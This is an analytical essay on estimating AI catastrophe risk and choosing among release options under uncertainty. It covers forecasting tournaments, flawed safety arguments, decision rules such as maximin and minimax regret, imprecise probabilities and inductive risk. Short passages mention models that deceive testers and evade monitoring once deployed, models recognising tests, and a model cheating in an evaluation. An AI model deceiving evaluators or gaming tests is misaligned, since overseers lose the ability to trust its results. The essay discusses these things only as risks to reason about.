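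To find out why the two camps disagreed, the institute later brought together 22 people with opposing views. The worried group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor report that much of the disagreement came from fundamental differences in worldview that go beyond AI. If so, a few more years of evidence about AI may not bring the two groups' estimates closer.

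By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and experts gave 8.6 per cent. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the results that occurred an average probability of 10 per cent, and experts gave 25 per cent.

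Faster progress is some reason to raise a forecast that assumed slow progress, but it doesn't show that the experts are more likely to be right about extinction. A forecaster must also judge whether very capable AI would kill everyone, and mathematics results provide little evidence about that. Across all participants, accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. Superforecasters have shown real skill, but over much shorter periods than the 74 years covered by a forecast of extinction by 2100. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study found that they could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could predict those 60 days ahead.

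The institute has since asked a panel of experts about a less extreme outcome, the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years because of AI. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers May and June 2026, the experts also gave forecasts assuming either slow or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. In September the institute launched *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), in which four leading AI models search the web and make their own forecasts.

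| Median probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, assuming slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, assuming rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, no assumption | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The experts' estimates for 2050 and 2100 are five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, so much of the uncertainty is about how fast AI will improve. The AI models' forecasts ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent by 2050.

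AI models have recently matched superforecasters on ordinary questions, which is some reason to take their forecasts seriously. However, *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger) found that more capable language models made worse forecasts when a quantity grew faster and faster and carried a risk of extreme values. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year earlier, AI models did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" A government comparing policies needs answers to such questions.

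Agreement between forecasters is good evidence only if they reached their views independently. AI models that can look up the experts' published figures are not independent of those experts, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the tournament's medians to influence later answers. People attracted to AI research or forecasting may also share beliefs that drew them to the field. The wording of a question can matter even more. In one comparison from the tournament, the public's median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5 per cent to 1 in 15 million when the phrasing changed.

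Disagreement among experts shows that the evidence has not settled how likely a catastrophe is, but it does not show that the risk is small or that every estimate is equally good. Nor does the range of their estimates set the bounds of an imprecise probability. Half the tournament's AI experts gave figures between 0.25 and 12 per cent, but that interval describes their opinions, and good evidence could support a narrower range or one partly outside it.

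A low forecast can also be misused. Some of the institute's experts expected smaller disasters to lead governments to impose protective rules before a catastrophe could occur. These experts assumed those rules when they gave their low figures, so the figures are not a reason to do without the rules.

Smaller disasters may eventually provide a better test of forecasters. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 per cent. Both groups thought that such an event, if it occurred, had a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. If such events are much rarer or much more frequent than a forecaster expected, that will be evidence against the forecaster's view of AI risk, though only weak evidence about extinction.

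### When the safety argument may be wrong

Forecasts based on judgement at least look uncertain. A calculation that puts a danger at one in a billion can look much firmer than it is, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain. Such a figure is the probability of catastrophe *if the argument behind it is sound*. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement "the safety argument is sound". Then:

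P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument gives a risk of one in a billion, or 10⁻⁹, and there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw. One also needs the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed. Ord and colleagues use 1 in 1,000 for this as well:

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The risk is now about one in a million, a thousand times the original figure of one in a billion. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so refining the calculation to give one in a trillion would hardly change the total.

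The answer depends heavily on P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is wrong. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what value to use for it. If it is 1 in 10, the total is 1 in 10,000, but if it is one in a million, the total is about two in a billion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) suggests a chance of 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 that the safety assessment for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, was wrong. That chance is an upper limit on the risk of disaster, and the risk would be that high only if a flawed assessment made disaster certain.

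At least one such risk calculation has turned out to be flawed. Physicists calculated a risk below two in a billion per year that an earlier American accelerator would create a kind of matter that could consume the Earth. Their argument had about 30 steps, so a 1-in-10,000 chance of an error in each would make the chance of at least one error about 0.3 per cent. After the machine had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the reasoning. Earlier arguments had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people can only observe a planet that has survived. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this, they put the risk even lower, below one in a trillion per year, and as far as anyone can tell the accelerator was safe despite the flaw in the original argument.

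In 1942, during the work that became the Manhattan Project, scientists faced a similar question about whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether nuclear reactions in the air could release energy faster than the atmosphere would lose it. They found that the reactions could not, and the first bomb test went ahead three years later. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recommends the same rigor to people who warn about AI.

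The scientists were right about the atmosphere, but this does not show how reliable that kind of calculation was. In 1954, designers at Los Alamos predicted that the Castle Bravo bomb would release the energy of 4 to 8 million tonnes of TNT. It released about 15 million, because they had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers were experts who knew the stakes, and they could correct their model afterwards, but a similar omission in the calculation about the atmosphere could have left nobody alive to correct it.

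An AI developer that claimed a one-in-a-billion risk would have a weaker argument than either group of physicists, because it has no tested theory of how its model works. If the chance that its argument is flawed is 1 in 10, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is 1 in 100, the risk is about 1 in 1,000, which is the threshold for the board's decision.

A possible flaw in the argument changes a moderate estimate much less. If someone argues for a 10 per cent risk, a 1-in-1,000 chance of error can raise the estimate to about 10.1 per cent at most. A possible flaw lowers estimates that are close to certainty. Axios reports that Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put the chance of doom at 99 per cent or more. If an argument for 99 per cent has a 1-in-5 chance of being flawed, and the risk would otherwise be 10 per cent, the overall estimate falls to about 81 per cent.

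Ord and colleagues recommend adding independent arguments. If two arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. A later safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider took a similar approach. It argued that any tiny black holes would quickly decay, and that if they didn't, cosmic rays would already have produced enough of them to destroy dense stars that astronomers can still see. A developer could combine tests, interpretability and monitoring in the same way, but these would not be independent if a model able to deceive the testers could also avoid detection once deployed.

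### Building a number from scenarios

Analysts can describe particular disasters and estimate how likely each one is, rather than asking for one overall figure. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one team write detailed scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate their likelihood and cost. Decision-makers would then combine the results, and the teams would repeat the process. Separating the teams is sensible because someone who has worked hard to make a scenario convincing may overestimate how likely it is.

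The proposal builds on an exercise that the United States requires of insurers. In one case, officials described a car bomb in Atlanta that spreads radioactive caesium, and specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind. Insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, lost business and injured workers. They could do this fairly well because they knew which buildings and employees they insured. They did not have to estimate how likely the attack was, but for AI the underwriters would have to estimate likelihood too.

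Carpenter and colleagues use a standard insurance model in which disasters occur at random and each causes a random loss. If such events occur at an average rate of λ per year and the average loss is E[Z], the expected loss over t years is:

expected loss = λ × t × E[Z]

Suppose an AI-assisted attack on a power grid would cost $200 billion. If the rate of such attacks is 1 in 1,000 per year, the expected loss is $200 million a year, but at 1 in 50,000 it is only $4 million. A detailed scenario can improve the estimate of the cost and suggest what would have to go wrong first, but it is much less helpful for estimating the rate when no such attack has ever happened.

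The scenarios can still be valuable. Carpenter and colleagues divide disasters into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined and those that nobody has imagined. An analyst who looks only at past disasters gives the other two groups no weight. Writing scenarios moves some disasters out of the third group, which no calculation can include. Spelling out the steps may also show that a frightening story is implausible. Carpenter and colleagues do not claim to remove the remaining ambiguity, because nobody knows how many disasters are still unimagined.

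Other proposals break a scenario into stages. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) mentions two that adapt methods from nuclear power and aviation. An analyst of cyberattacks might multiply the number of criminal groups by the attempts each makes per year and the chance that an attempt succeeds. With 20 groups, five attempts each and a 2 per cent chance of success, the result is two successful attacks a year. If a new model doubled the chance of success, there would be four, and if it also attracted 20 more groups, there would be eight. Testers can measure how much a model helps in a simulated attack, but they must judge how closely the simulation resembles a real company's defences, and they have no way to measure how many more criminals would try.

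Bates argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that multiplying uncertain stages can also give a misleading picture of the result. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI was about 1.6 per cent, but he thought the inputs were uncertain by several orders of magnitude and that a single figure hid this. Suppose, for example, that a catastrophe requires three independent steps, and that each has a probability of either 10 or 90 per cent, with both values equally likely.

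| Steps with a 90% probability | Chance of this case | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 in 8 | 72.9% |
| Two | 3 in 8 | 8.1% |
| One | 3 in 8 | 0.9% |
| None | 1 in 8 | 0.1% |

The average risk is 12.5 per cent, although in seven of the eight cases the risk is about 8 per cent or less. A board that maximises expected utility should use the average, almost three quarters of which comes from the case in which all three steps are likely. The most useful research would therefore test whether all three steps are likely. Until that is known, the estimate depends mainly on the judgement that this case has one chance in eight. If the analyst had given it one chance in eighty, and raised the chances of the other cases in proportion, the average would have been about 5 per cent.

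## How can one choose when the probabilities are unknown?

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for people who cannot give each outcome a single probability. Some use no probabilities, and others use a range of them. The rules often lead to different choices, so it helps to apply them all to one decision.

The board can release its new model to everyone now, hold it back, or release it in stages, moving to each stage only if the previous one went well. The table shows invented values for each option in three possible states. In the benign state, releasing the model to everyone would do no serious harm. In the second, it would cause harm the company could repair, such as a wave of fraud. In the third, it would cause a catastrophe. A staged release loses much less than a full release in the third state, on the assumption that the company would discover the danger among its first customers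 and withdraw the model.

| Option | Benign | Reparable harm | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 | −50 | −400 |
| Staged release | 70 | 20 | −60 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the board had probabilities, it could calculate expected utilities in the usual way. Let the chance of reparable harm be 0.2 and the chance of catastrophe be p, which leaves 0.8 − p for the benign state:

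Release now: 100 × (0.8 − p) − 50 × 0.2 − 400p = 70 − 500p

Staged release: 70 × (0.8 − p) + 20 × 0.2 − 60p = 60 − 130p

Hold back: 0

Releasing now is best if p is below about 2.7 per cent, a staged release is best if p is between that and about 46 per cent, and holding back is best if p is higher. The board therefore doesn't need to know p exactly. Directors who put it at 5 and 20 per cent would vote the same way, but directors who put it at 2 and 4 per cent would not.

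### Rules that use no probabilities

Under maximin, the most cautious rule, the board chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes here are −400, −60 and 0, so the board would hold the model back. The statistician Abraham Wald thought this kind of rule was generally reasonable when the probabilities do not exist or the decision-maker does not know them.

Maximin ranks options only by their worst cases. If the model would cure a common cancer, a staged release might be worth a million in the benign state instead of 70, but the board would still have to hold back. It would also have to hold back if the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion.

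The rule of planning for the worst case makes more sense against an opponent. A criminal will look for the one request that defeats a model's safeguards, so the people designing those safeguards have good reason to follow the rule. But whether a model causes harm depends only partly on people who are trying to cause it.

Leonard Savage, who developed the standard theory of choice with subjective probabilities, proposed another rule, minimax regret, in 1951. For each state, the board works out each option's regret, which is how much worse the option is than the best one in that state. It then chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

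| Option | Regret if benign | Regret if reparable harm | Regret if catastrophe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0 | 70 | 400 | 400 |
| Staged release | 30 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Hold back | 100 | 20 | 0 | 100 |

Under the minimax regret rule, the board should choose a staged release. Unlike maximin, this rule counts a missed benefit as a loss, so holding back a harmless model has a regret of 100.

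However, the result depends on which options are on the list. A director might propose holding the model back and spending the launch budget on defences against AI-assisted attacks. This would waste 40 in the first two states but would be worth 50 in the third, because the defences would also work against other companies' models. The best value in the catastrophe column is now 50, so the largest regret of a staged release rises to 110. Simply holding back still has a largest regret of 100, and the new option has one of 140. Under the rule, the board should now simply hold back, although it has learned nothing about the model and does not want the new option.

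Someone who cares about missed opportunities and is deciding alone can reasonably care which opportunities exist. But if an organisation decides this way, whoever lists the options can change the decision by adding one that nobody will choose.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a compromise between the best and worst outcomes. The board chooses a number α between 0 and 1 to represent its optimism, and values each option at:

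α × best outcome + (1 − α) × worst outcome

For the three options, this gives:

Release now: 100α − 400(1 − α) = 500α − 400

Staged release: 70α − 60(1 − α) = 130α − 60

Hold back: 0

The board should hold back if α is below about 0.46, release now if it is above about 0.92, and choose a staged release in between. Only an extreme optimist would release now, but the board cannot learn what its α should be from evidence about the model. The rule also leaves out the middle column, so its recommendation would stay the same even if the value of a staged release under reparable harm fell from 20 to −60.

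### Ellsberg's urn

Maximin, minimax regret and Hurwicz's rule make no use of what the board knows about how likely the states are. The board may have good reason to think a catastrophe unlikely, even if it cannot say how unlikely. Daniel Ellsberg argued that people in this position can reasonably treat vague chances differently from known ones.

An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red. The other 60 are black or yellow, in unknown proportions. Someone will draw one ball at random, and you can win $100 by betting on its colour. You first choose between betting on red and betting on black, and then between betting on "red or yellow" and betting on "black or yellow". Many people prefer red in the first choice and "black or yellow" in the second. Those bets have known chances of winning, one third and two thirds.

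No set of probabilities fits these preferences. If r, b and y are the probabilities of the three colours, preferring red to black implies that r > b. Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" implies that b + y > r + y, and therefore that b > r. Savage's theory rules out this pattern because both bets in each pair pay the same if a yellow ball is drawn, so that outcome should not affect either choice.

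Ellsberg tried such choices on economists and statisticians. Some changed their answers when they saw the conflict, but others, including Savage, did not. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described this behaviour as deliberate and orderly. He thought many people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than in their best estimates. The three rules without probabilities can't explain this, because every bet has a best outcome of $100 and a worst outcome of nothing.

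Whether the preferences are rational is less clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes an alternative explanation by the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein. In ordinary life, a person who offers you a bet may know something you don't, or may be able to change the odds, and people may carry this suspicion over to an urn where it does not apply. Some experiments have also found the pattern less common than researchers usually assume. Still, people who understand the conflict and keep their preferences are harder to dismiss as confused. Their example gives the board some reason to think it may treat a measured error rate differently from a guess about catastrophe.

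Ellsberg also proposed a rule. Suppose the board's best estimate of p is 2 per cent, but it considers anything from 0.1 to 10 per cent reasonable. (How it could justify such a range is a separate problem.) Let ρ be its confidence in the best estimate. It then values each option at:

ρ × expected utility at the best estimate + (1 − ρ) × lowest expected utility in the range

At 2 per cent, releasing now is worth 60 and a staged release is worth 57.4. At 10 per cent, where both values are lowest, releasing now is worth 20 and a staged release is worth 47. Releasing now is better only if ρ is above about 0.91, so even modest doubt about the estimate would favour a staged release.

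### Choosing with a range

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, studied a rule that doesn't require a best estimate of the probability. Under this rule, the board calculates each option's expected utility at every probability in its range and chooses the option whose lowest result is highest.

| Option | Expected utility at p = 0.1% | Expected utility at p = 10% |
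|---|---|---|
| Release now | 69.5 | 20 |
| Staged release | 59.9 | 47 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 |

The board should choose a staged release, because 47 is the highest of the lowest values. This rule, maximin expected utility, is much less extreme than maximin because it assumes the worst probability in the range, not the worst outcome. It also explains the choices in Ellsberg's experiment. The chance of drawing red is always one third, while the chance of drawing black could be zero. The chance of drawing red or yellow could be as low as one third, while the chance of drawing black or yellow is always two thirds.

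Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain conditions must choose as if following this rule. Two of the conditions differ from the standard theory. The first requires that if you prefer one gamble to another, you still prefer it after both are mixed in the same proportion with a sure payment. The standard theory requires this for a mixture with any gamble. The second condition, uncertainty aversion, says that if two gambles seem equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. For example, someone might like bets on black and yellow equally in Ellsberg's urn. If she tosses a fair coin to decide between the two bets, her chance of winning is one third, whatever the proportions of black and yellow. The condition allows her to prefer the coin toss to either bet because it hedges against the unknown proportions.

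The theorem shows that the rule is coherent, but not that the board must accept the conditions or that its range should stop at 10 per cent. In this example, the lower end of the range does not affect the choice, so a board with a range of 0.1 to 10 per cent would choose the same option as a board with a range of 9 to 10 per cent. Whoever proposes the highest figure that the board will take seriously therefore has great influence over the decision.

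The opposite rule compares options at their most favourable probabilities. Troffaes (2018) compares it with five other rules in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*. Under this rule, the board would release now, because releasing now has the higher maximum expected utility (69.5 against 59.9). Hurwicz also considered weighting the highest expected utility by α and the lowest by 1 − α. With this range, the board would release now only if α were above about 0.74.

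The philosopher Isaac Levi permitted any option that has the highest expected utility at some probability in the range. Releasing now is best at probabilities below 2.7 per cent, and a staged release is best at higher ones. The board may therefore choose either, but it may not hold back, because that is never best within the range.

Levi's rule is slightly stricter than maximality, which permits an option unless some other option does better at every probability. For example, a faster staged release with values of 75, 10 and −175 has an expected utility of 62 − 250p. It does better than the original staged release when p is below about 1.7 per cent, and better than releasing now when p is above 3.2 per cent. Maximality permits it because neither of those options beats it throughout the range, but Levi's rule excludes it because it is never the best of the three.

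Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues explain in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that Levi's rule, maximality and maximin expected utility all reject an option if another has a higher expected utility at every probability in the range. All three therefore rule out holding back, since releasing now and a staged release both have positive expected utilities throughout the range. Holding back becomes permissible only if the range extends to about 46 per cent.

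### Can a range lead to certain loss?

A person who uses a range of probabilities may make a series of choices that is certain to leave her worse off than another series she could have made. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines someone offered two bets in a row on whether it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who accepts both gains $5 whatever the weather, but a person who uses a range may reject both.

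Suppose someone puts the chance of rain between 10 and 80 per cent. Bet A is worth accepting if the chance is below 60 per cent, and bet B if it is above 40 per cent. Her range includes chances above and below each threshold, so a permissive rule lets her refuse A and then refuse B. If she does, she gives up the certain $5 she would have made by accepting both, even though she knew from the start that both were coming. Someone with a single probability would accept at least one bet, because every probability is below 60 per cent or above 40 per cent.

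The board could make a similar mistake. Levi's rule permits a staged release, so the board spends 5 on the monitoring that a staged release requires. The rule also permits releasing now, so the next day the board does that instead and leaves the monitoring unused. Its results in the three states are 95, −55 and −405, each 5 worse than if it had released the model at the start.

Elga considers several ways to avoid this and rejects them. One is to bet according to the midpoint of the range, here 45 per cent. He argues that if the evidence does not justify a probability of exactly 45 per cent, it is odd that it should justify betting as if the probability were 45 per cent. Another is to plan to accept B after refusing A. Elga replies that someone who cares only about money has no reason to keep to the plan, since B offers the same gains and losses whether or not she refused A. He concludes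 that a perfectly rational person has a precise probability for everything.

Elga had listed maximin expected utility among the rules that can permit refusing both bets. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) withdraws that claim and concedes that his criticism does not apply to the rule. A person who follows this rule and looks ahead can see that if she accepts A, she will also accept B, because the two bets together guarantee her $5. She can also see that if she refuses A, she will refuse B and get nothing. She therefore accepts A.

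But Elga notes that this rule can require a person to pay to avoid information. A coin puzzle by the philosopher Roger White, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, helps show how. A friend takes a fair coin and a statement you know nothing about. She writes the statement on one side and its denial on the other, with the true one on the heads side. She paints over the coin so that you can't tell heads from tails, and then tosses it.

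Before you look, the chance of heads is one half. A bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails is worth $2.50 on average, so you would accept it. If you look and see the statement on top, the coin has landed heads only if the statement is true, and you have no idea whether it is. Your range for the probability of heads is now 0 to 100 per cent. The bet's lowest expected value is −$10, so you would refuse it, as you would if you saw the denial. You would therefore pay up to $2.50 not to look.

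A clean result on a safety test can be hard to interpret if the model may have recognised the test. A board that followed maximin expected utility might then prefer not to see the result, even if the test cost nothing. This would be a bad habit for an organisation that has to decide which safety tests to run.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply to Elga that his assumptions are too strong and that a person with a range of probabilities can make reasonable series of decisions. According to the encyclopedia, they also think his argument would equally show that any two goods can be ranked, whereas many people think some cannot.

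Companies and governments have a more practical reply, because they can decide on a series of steps at once. If the person in Elga's example chooses between accepting both bets, only A, only B or neither, Levi's rule excludes refusing both, because accepting both is better by $5 whatever the probability. Similarly, the board could approve the monitoring and the staged release in one resolution that its managers must follow. This works only for choices that the board can foresee. For other choices, using a single probability still gives the board some protection against contradicting itself.

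Even if Elga is right, his argument doesn't determine which probability the board should use. He points out that the argument doesn't settle whether two people with the same evidence could rationally have different precise probabilities.

### When one loss outweighs everything else

In the first table, the loss from a catastrophe after releasing now is only four times the gain from a benign release. That ratio might suit a costly accident but is far too low for human extinction. If the board multiplies both losses in the catastrophe column by 10,000, they become −4,000,000 for releasing now and −600,000 for a staged release. Releasing now is then best only if p is below about 1 in 340,000, and holding back is best if p is above about 1 in 10,000. The board's whole range lies above the second threshold, so Levi's rule and maximin expected utility now both require holding back. Minimax regret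 also requires it.

With stakes this large, the ordinary benefits hardly matter, and the decision depends almost entirely on which option has the lowest chance of catastrophe. This is acceptable if there is good evidence about those chances, but very small chances are the hardest to estimate. The table also assumes that holding back is perfectly safe. Suppose instead that holding back let a careless rival get ahead, and that this added 1 in 1,000 to the chance of a catastrophe worth −4,000,000. The expected utility of holding back would then be −4,000, which is worse than a staged release whenever p is below about 0.7 per cent. Someone can therefore reverse the decision by making such a story seem even slightly credible.

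Philosophers call it "fanaticism" to let a tiny chance of an enormous outcome outweigh everything else. One way to avoid it is to ignore any chance below some limit, such as one in 100,000. But a thousand releases that each carry a one-in-a-million chance of disaster together carry a chance of about 1 in 1,000, and a board using this limit would have ignored the risk from every one of them. Another way is to cap how bad any outcome can count as being. But near the cap, the deaths of a billion people would count as hardly worse than the deaths of half a billion.

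Neither solution is satisfactory, but the company can make part of the decision without a satisfactory one. If the first stage of a staged release would reveal the danger while the company could still contain it, the loss from that option stays at 60 however bad a full catastrophe would be. With a loss of 4,000,000 for releasing now, a staged release is then best at every p from about 1 in 400,000 to 46 per cent. A larger catastrophe makes a staged release a worse option only to the extent that it could happen during the first stages.

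### States that nobody listed

Even a cautious rule covers only the states the board has listed. Suppose the board has not thought of an epidemic that the model would help doctors to stop. Releasing now might then be worth 200, a staged release 150 and holding back −500. Adding this state lowers the worst outcome of holding back to −500, so a board using maximin would switch from holding back to a staged release. Or suppose the board has overlooked a thief who could steal the model's parameters once the company starts serving its first customers. If the theft would cause a loss of 400 under either kind of release, the largest regret of a staged release rises to 400, and a board using minimax regret would hold back.

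Giving a range of probabilities doesn't solve this problem. A range of 0.1 to 10 per cent reflects doubt about the chance of a catastrophe that the board has thought of, but doesn't account for dangers it hasn't considered. Andreoletti and colleagues warn that technology developers often ignore severe uncertainty because exact methods handle it badly, and that many disasters come from scenarios that designers had ruled out as too unlikely.

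Hansson's method of hypothetical retrospection relies less on numbers. The board imagines several ways the future might unfold after each option. For each one, it asks whether it could look back and defend its choice, given what it knew and valued when it chose. The board looks for an option that is morally acceptable from every one of these viewpoints. After a catastrophe, the board would find it hard to defend having released the model to everyone when it thought the chance of one might be as high as 10 per cent. If the model turned out to be harmless, the board could easily defend a staged release that had lost it some early sales.

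This resembles minimax regret, except that the board is not at fault for failing to know the future. Like minimax regret, it covers only the futures someone has imagined, although describing them in detail may bring overlooked ones to mind. Collingridge's advice to keep options open also helps with unforeseen harms, but not with stolen parameters or harm that becomes visible only after many years.

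### Which recommendations survive a change of rule?

With the original values, the main rules give these results.

| Rule | What the board must supply | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | One probability of catastrophe | Release now below 2.7%, hold back above 46%, staged release in between |
| Maximin | No probabilities | Hold back |
| Minimax regret | No probabilities | Staged release |
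| Hurwicz | A degree of optimism, α | Hold back below 0.46, release now above 0.92, staged release in between |
| Maximin expected utility | A range, here 0.1–10% | Staged release |
| Levi | A range, here 0.1–10% | Release now or staged release |

A recommendation is independent of the decision rule only when the recommended option is better in every state. For example, if a safeguard improves a staged release by 5 in every state, every rule in the table ranks the improved version above the original. The board should therefore look for such safeguards before it argues about probabilities.

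The case for releasing now is fragile because it requires confidence that p is below 2.7 per cent, extreme optimism, or a rule such as Levi's that also permits a staged release. Unless the stakes are far larger than in the table, the case for holding back requires maximin, a pessimistic α, or a belief that p could be as high as 46 per cent.

A staged release does well under most of the rules, but the invented values favour it. Its loss in a catastrophe is only 60 because the table assumes the company would find the danger early. If that loss were more than 100, minimax regret would recommend holding back. If it were more than 330, maximin expected utility would recommend releasing now, because a staged release would provide too little protection to justify the benefits given up. If the loss were the full 400, no rule in the table would recommend a staged release. Maximin and minimax regret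 would recommend holding back, while Levi's rule and maximin expected utility would recommend releasing now. The board would therefore gain more from finding out whether its first stage would contain a catastrophe than from agreeing on a rule.

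## How much evidence of danger justifies restricting a system?

The board's testers usually have to conclude either that a new model could help someone carry out a serious attack or that they have found no good reason to think so. The board restricts the model in the first case and leaves it alone in the second. A needless restriction deprives customers of a useful product, while a missed danger may get people killed. If the testers demand stronger evidence before they call a model dangerous, they will cause fewer needless restrictions but miss more dangers. They cannot work out the right balance from evidence about the model alone.

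The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that the strength of evidence scientists require before accepting a hypothesis should depend on how bad a mistake would be. No amount of evidence proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has judged that the evidence is strong enough. For example, we should be much surer that a drug contains no lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, a review of a book by the philosopher Daniel Steel, draws the same kind of contrast between errors about medicines and errors about quasars.

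### A threshold from the costs of error

Suppose a needless restriction costs 1, a missed danger costs 50, and a correct decision costs nothing. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected costs are:

Restrict: (1 − p) × 1

Do not restrict: p × 50

Restricting is cheaper when p × 50 is greater than 1 − p, which means when p is above 1/51, or about 2 per cent. In general, the threshold p* is:

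p* = cost of a needless restriction / (cost of a needless restriction + cost of a missed danger)

A regulator who restricted 1,000 models that each had a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous would therefore restrict about 980 of them needlessly, at a cost of 980. Restricting none of them would miss about 20 dangerous models, at a cost of 1,000. The board's first calculation used the same formula with costs of 10 and 50, which gave a threshold of one in six.

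The threshold also determines how much evidence the board needs. Suppose the board puts the chance of danger at 1 per cent before testing, which is odds of 1 to 99. Seeing a warning sign multiplies those odds by how many times more likely the sign is in a dangerous model than in a harmless one.

| Cost of a missed danger (a needless restriction costs 1) | Threshold | How many times likelier the warning sign must be in a dangerous model |
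|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99 |
| 9 | 10% | 11 |
| 50 | 2% | About 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | No warning sign needed |

If restricting a safe system is as harmful as failing to restrict a dangerous one, only very strong evidence of danger justifies a restriction. An ambiguous test result is enough if failing to restrict a dangerous system is 50 times as harmful as restricting a safe one.

The formula assumes that a restriction removes the danger completely. If it prevented only a fifth of the harm, perhaps because criminals could soon get a similar model elsewhere, the 50 in the formula would become 10 and the threshold would rise to 1/11, or about 9 per cent. A patient waiting for a new treatment and a bank worried about fraud will also disagree about the size of the losses. The formula doesn't help a board find p either. If the evidence supports any value from 0.1 to 10 per cent, a threshold of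 2 per cent falls inside that range, and the board still needs some rule for choosing.

### Can evaluators leave the decision to others?

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Richard Jeffrey (1956) replied to Rudner that scientists do not have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is, and other people can combine that probability with their own values. Jeffrey pointed out that the same finding may serve many purposes. A batch of polio vaccine might go to children or to monkeys, and no single standard of evidence suits both. This argument works well for a general-purpose AI model. If testers report a 3 per cent chance that the model gives dangerous medical advice, a hospital with a 1 per cent threshold can refuse it and a bookshop with a 20 per cent threshold can use it.

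Heather Douglas (2000) showed in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that scientists make value judgements before anyone reports a probability. Scientists who studied whether dioxin causes cancer examined slides of rats' livers, and experts disagreed about which slides showed tumours. Counting the doubtful slides as tumours risks overstating the danger of dioxin, while counting them as healthy risks understating it.

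AI evaluators have to interpret many ambiguous results. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, depended heavily on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. METR published all the estimates so that a cautious reader could use the highest, which is close to what Jeffrey recommended. But publishing every version soon becomes impractical, because ten such yes-or-no choices would produce 1,024 of them. Evaluators also decide which dangers to look for and when to stop trying to provoke them. For the gravest harms, they have no well-founded probability to report.

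Evaluators can therefore only partly follow Jeffrey. They can publish their counts, say how they treated doubtful cases, and show whether treating those cases differently would change the conclusion. But any probability they give the board will depend partly on someone's values, so it matters who employs them and which mistake their employer would rather avoid.

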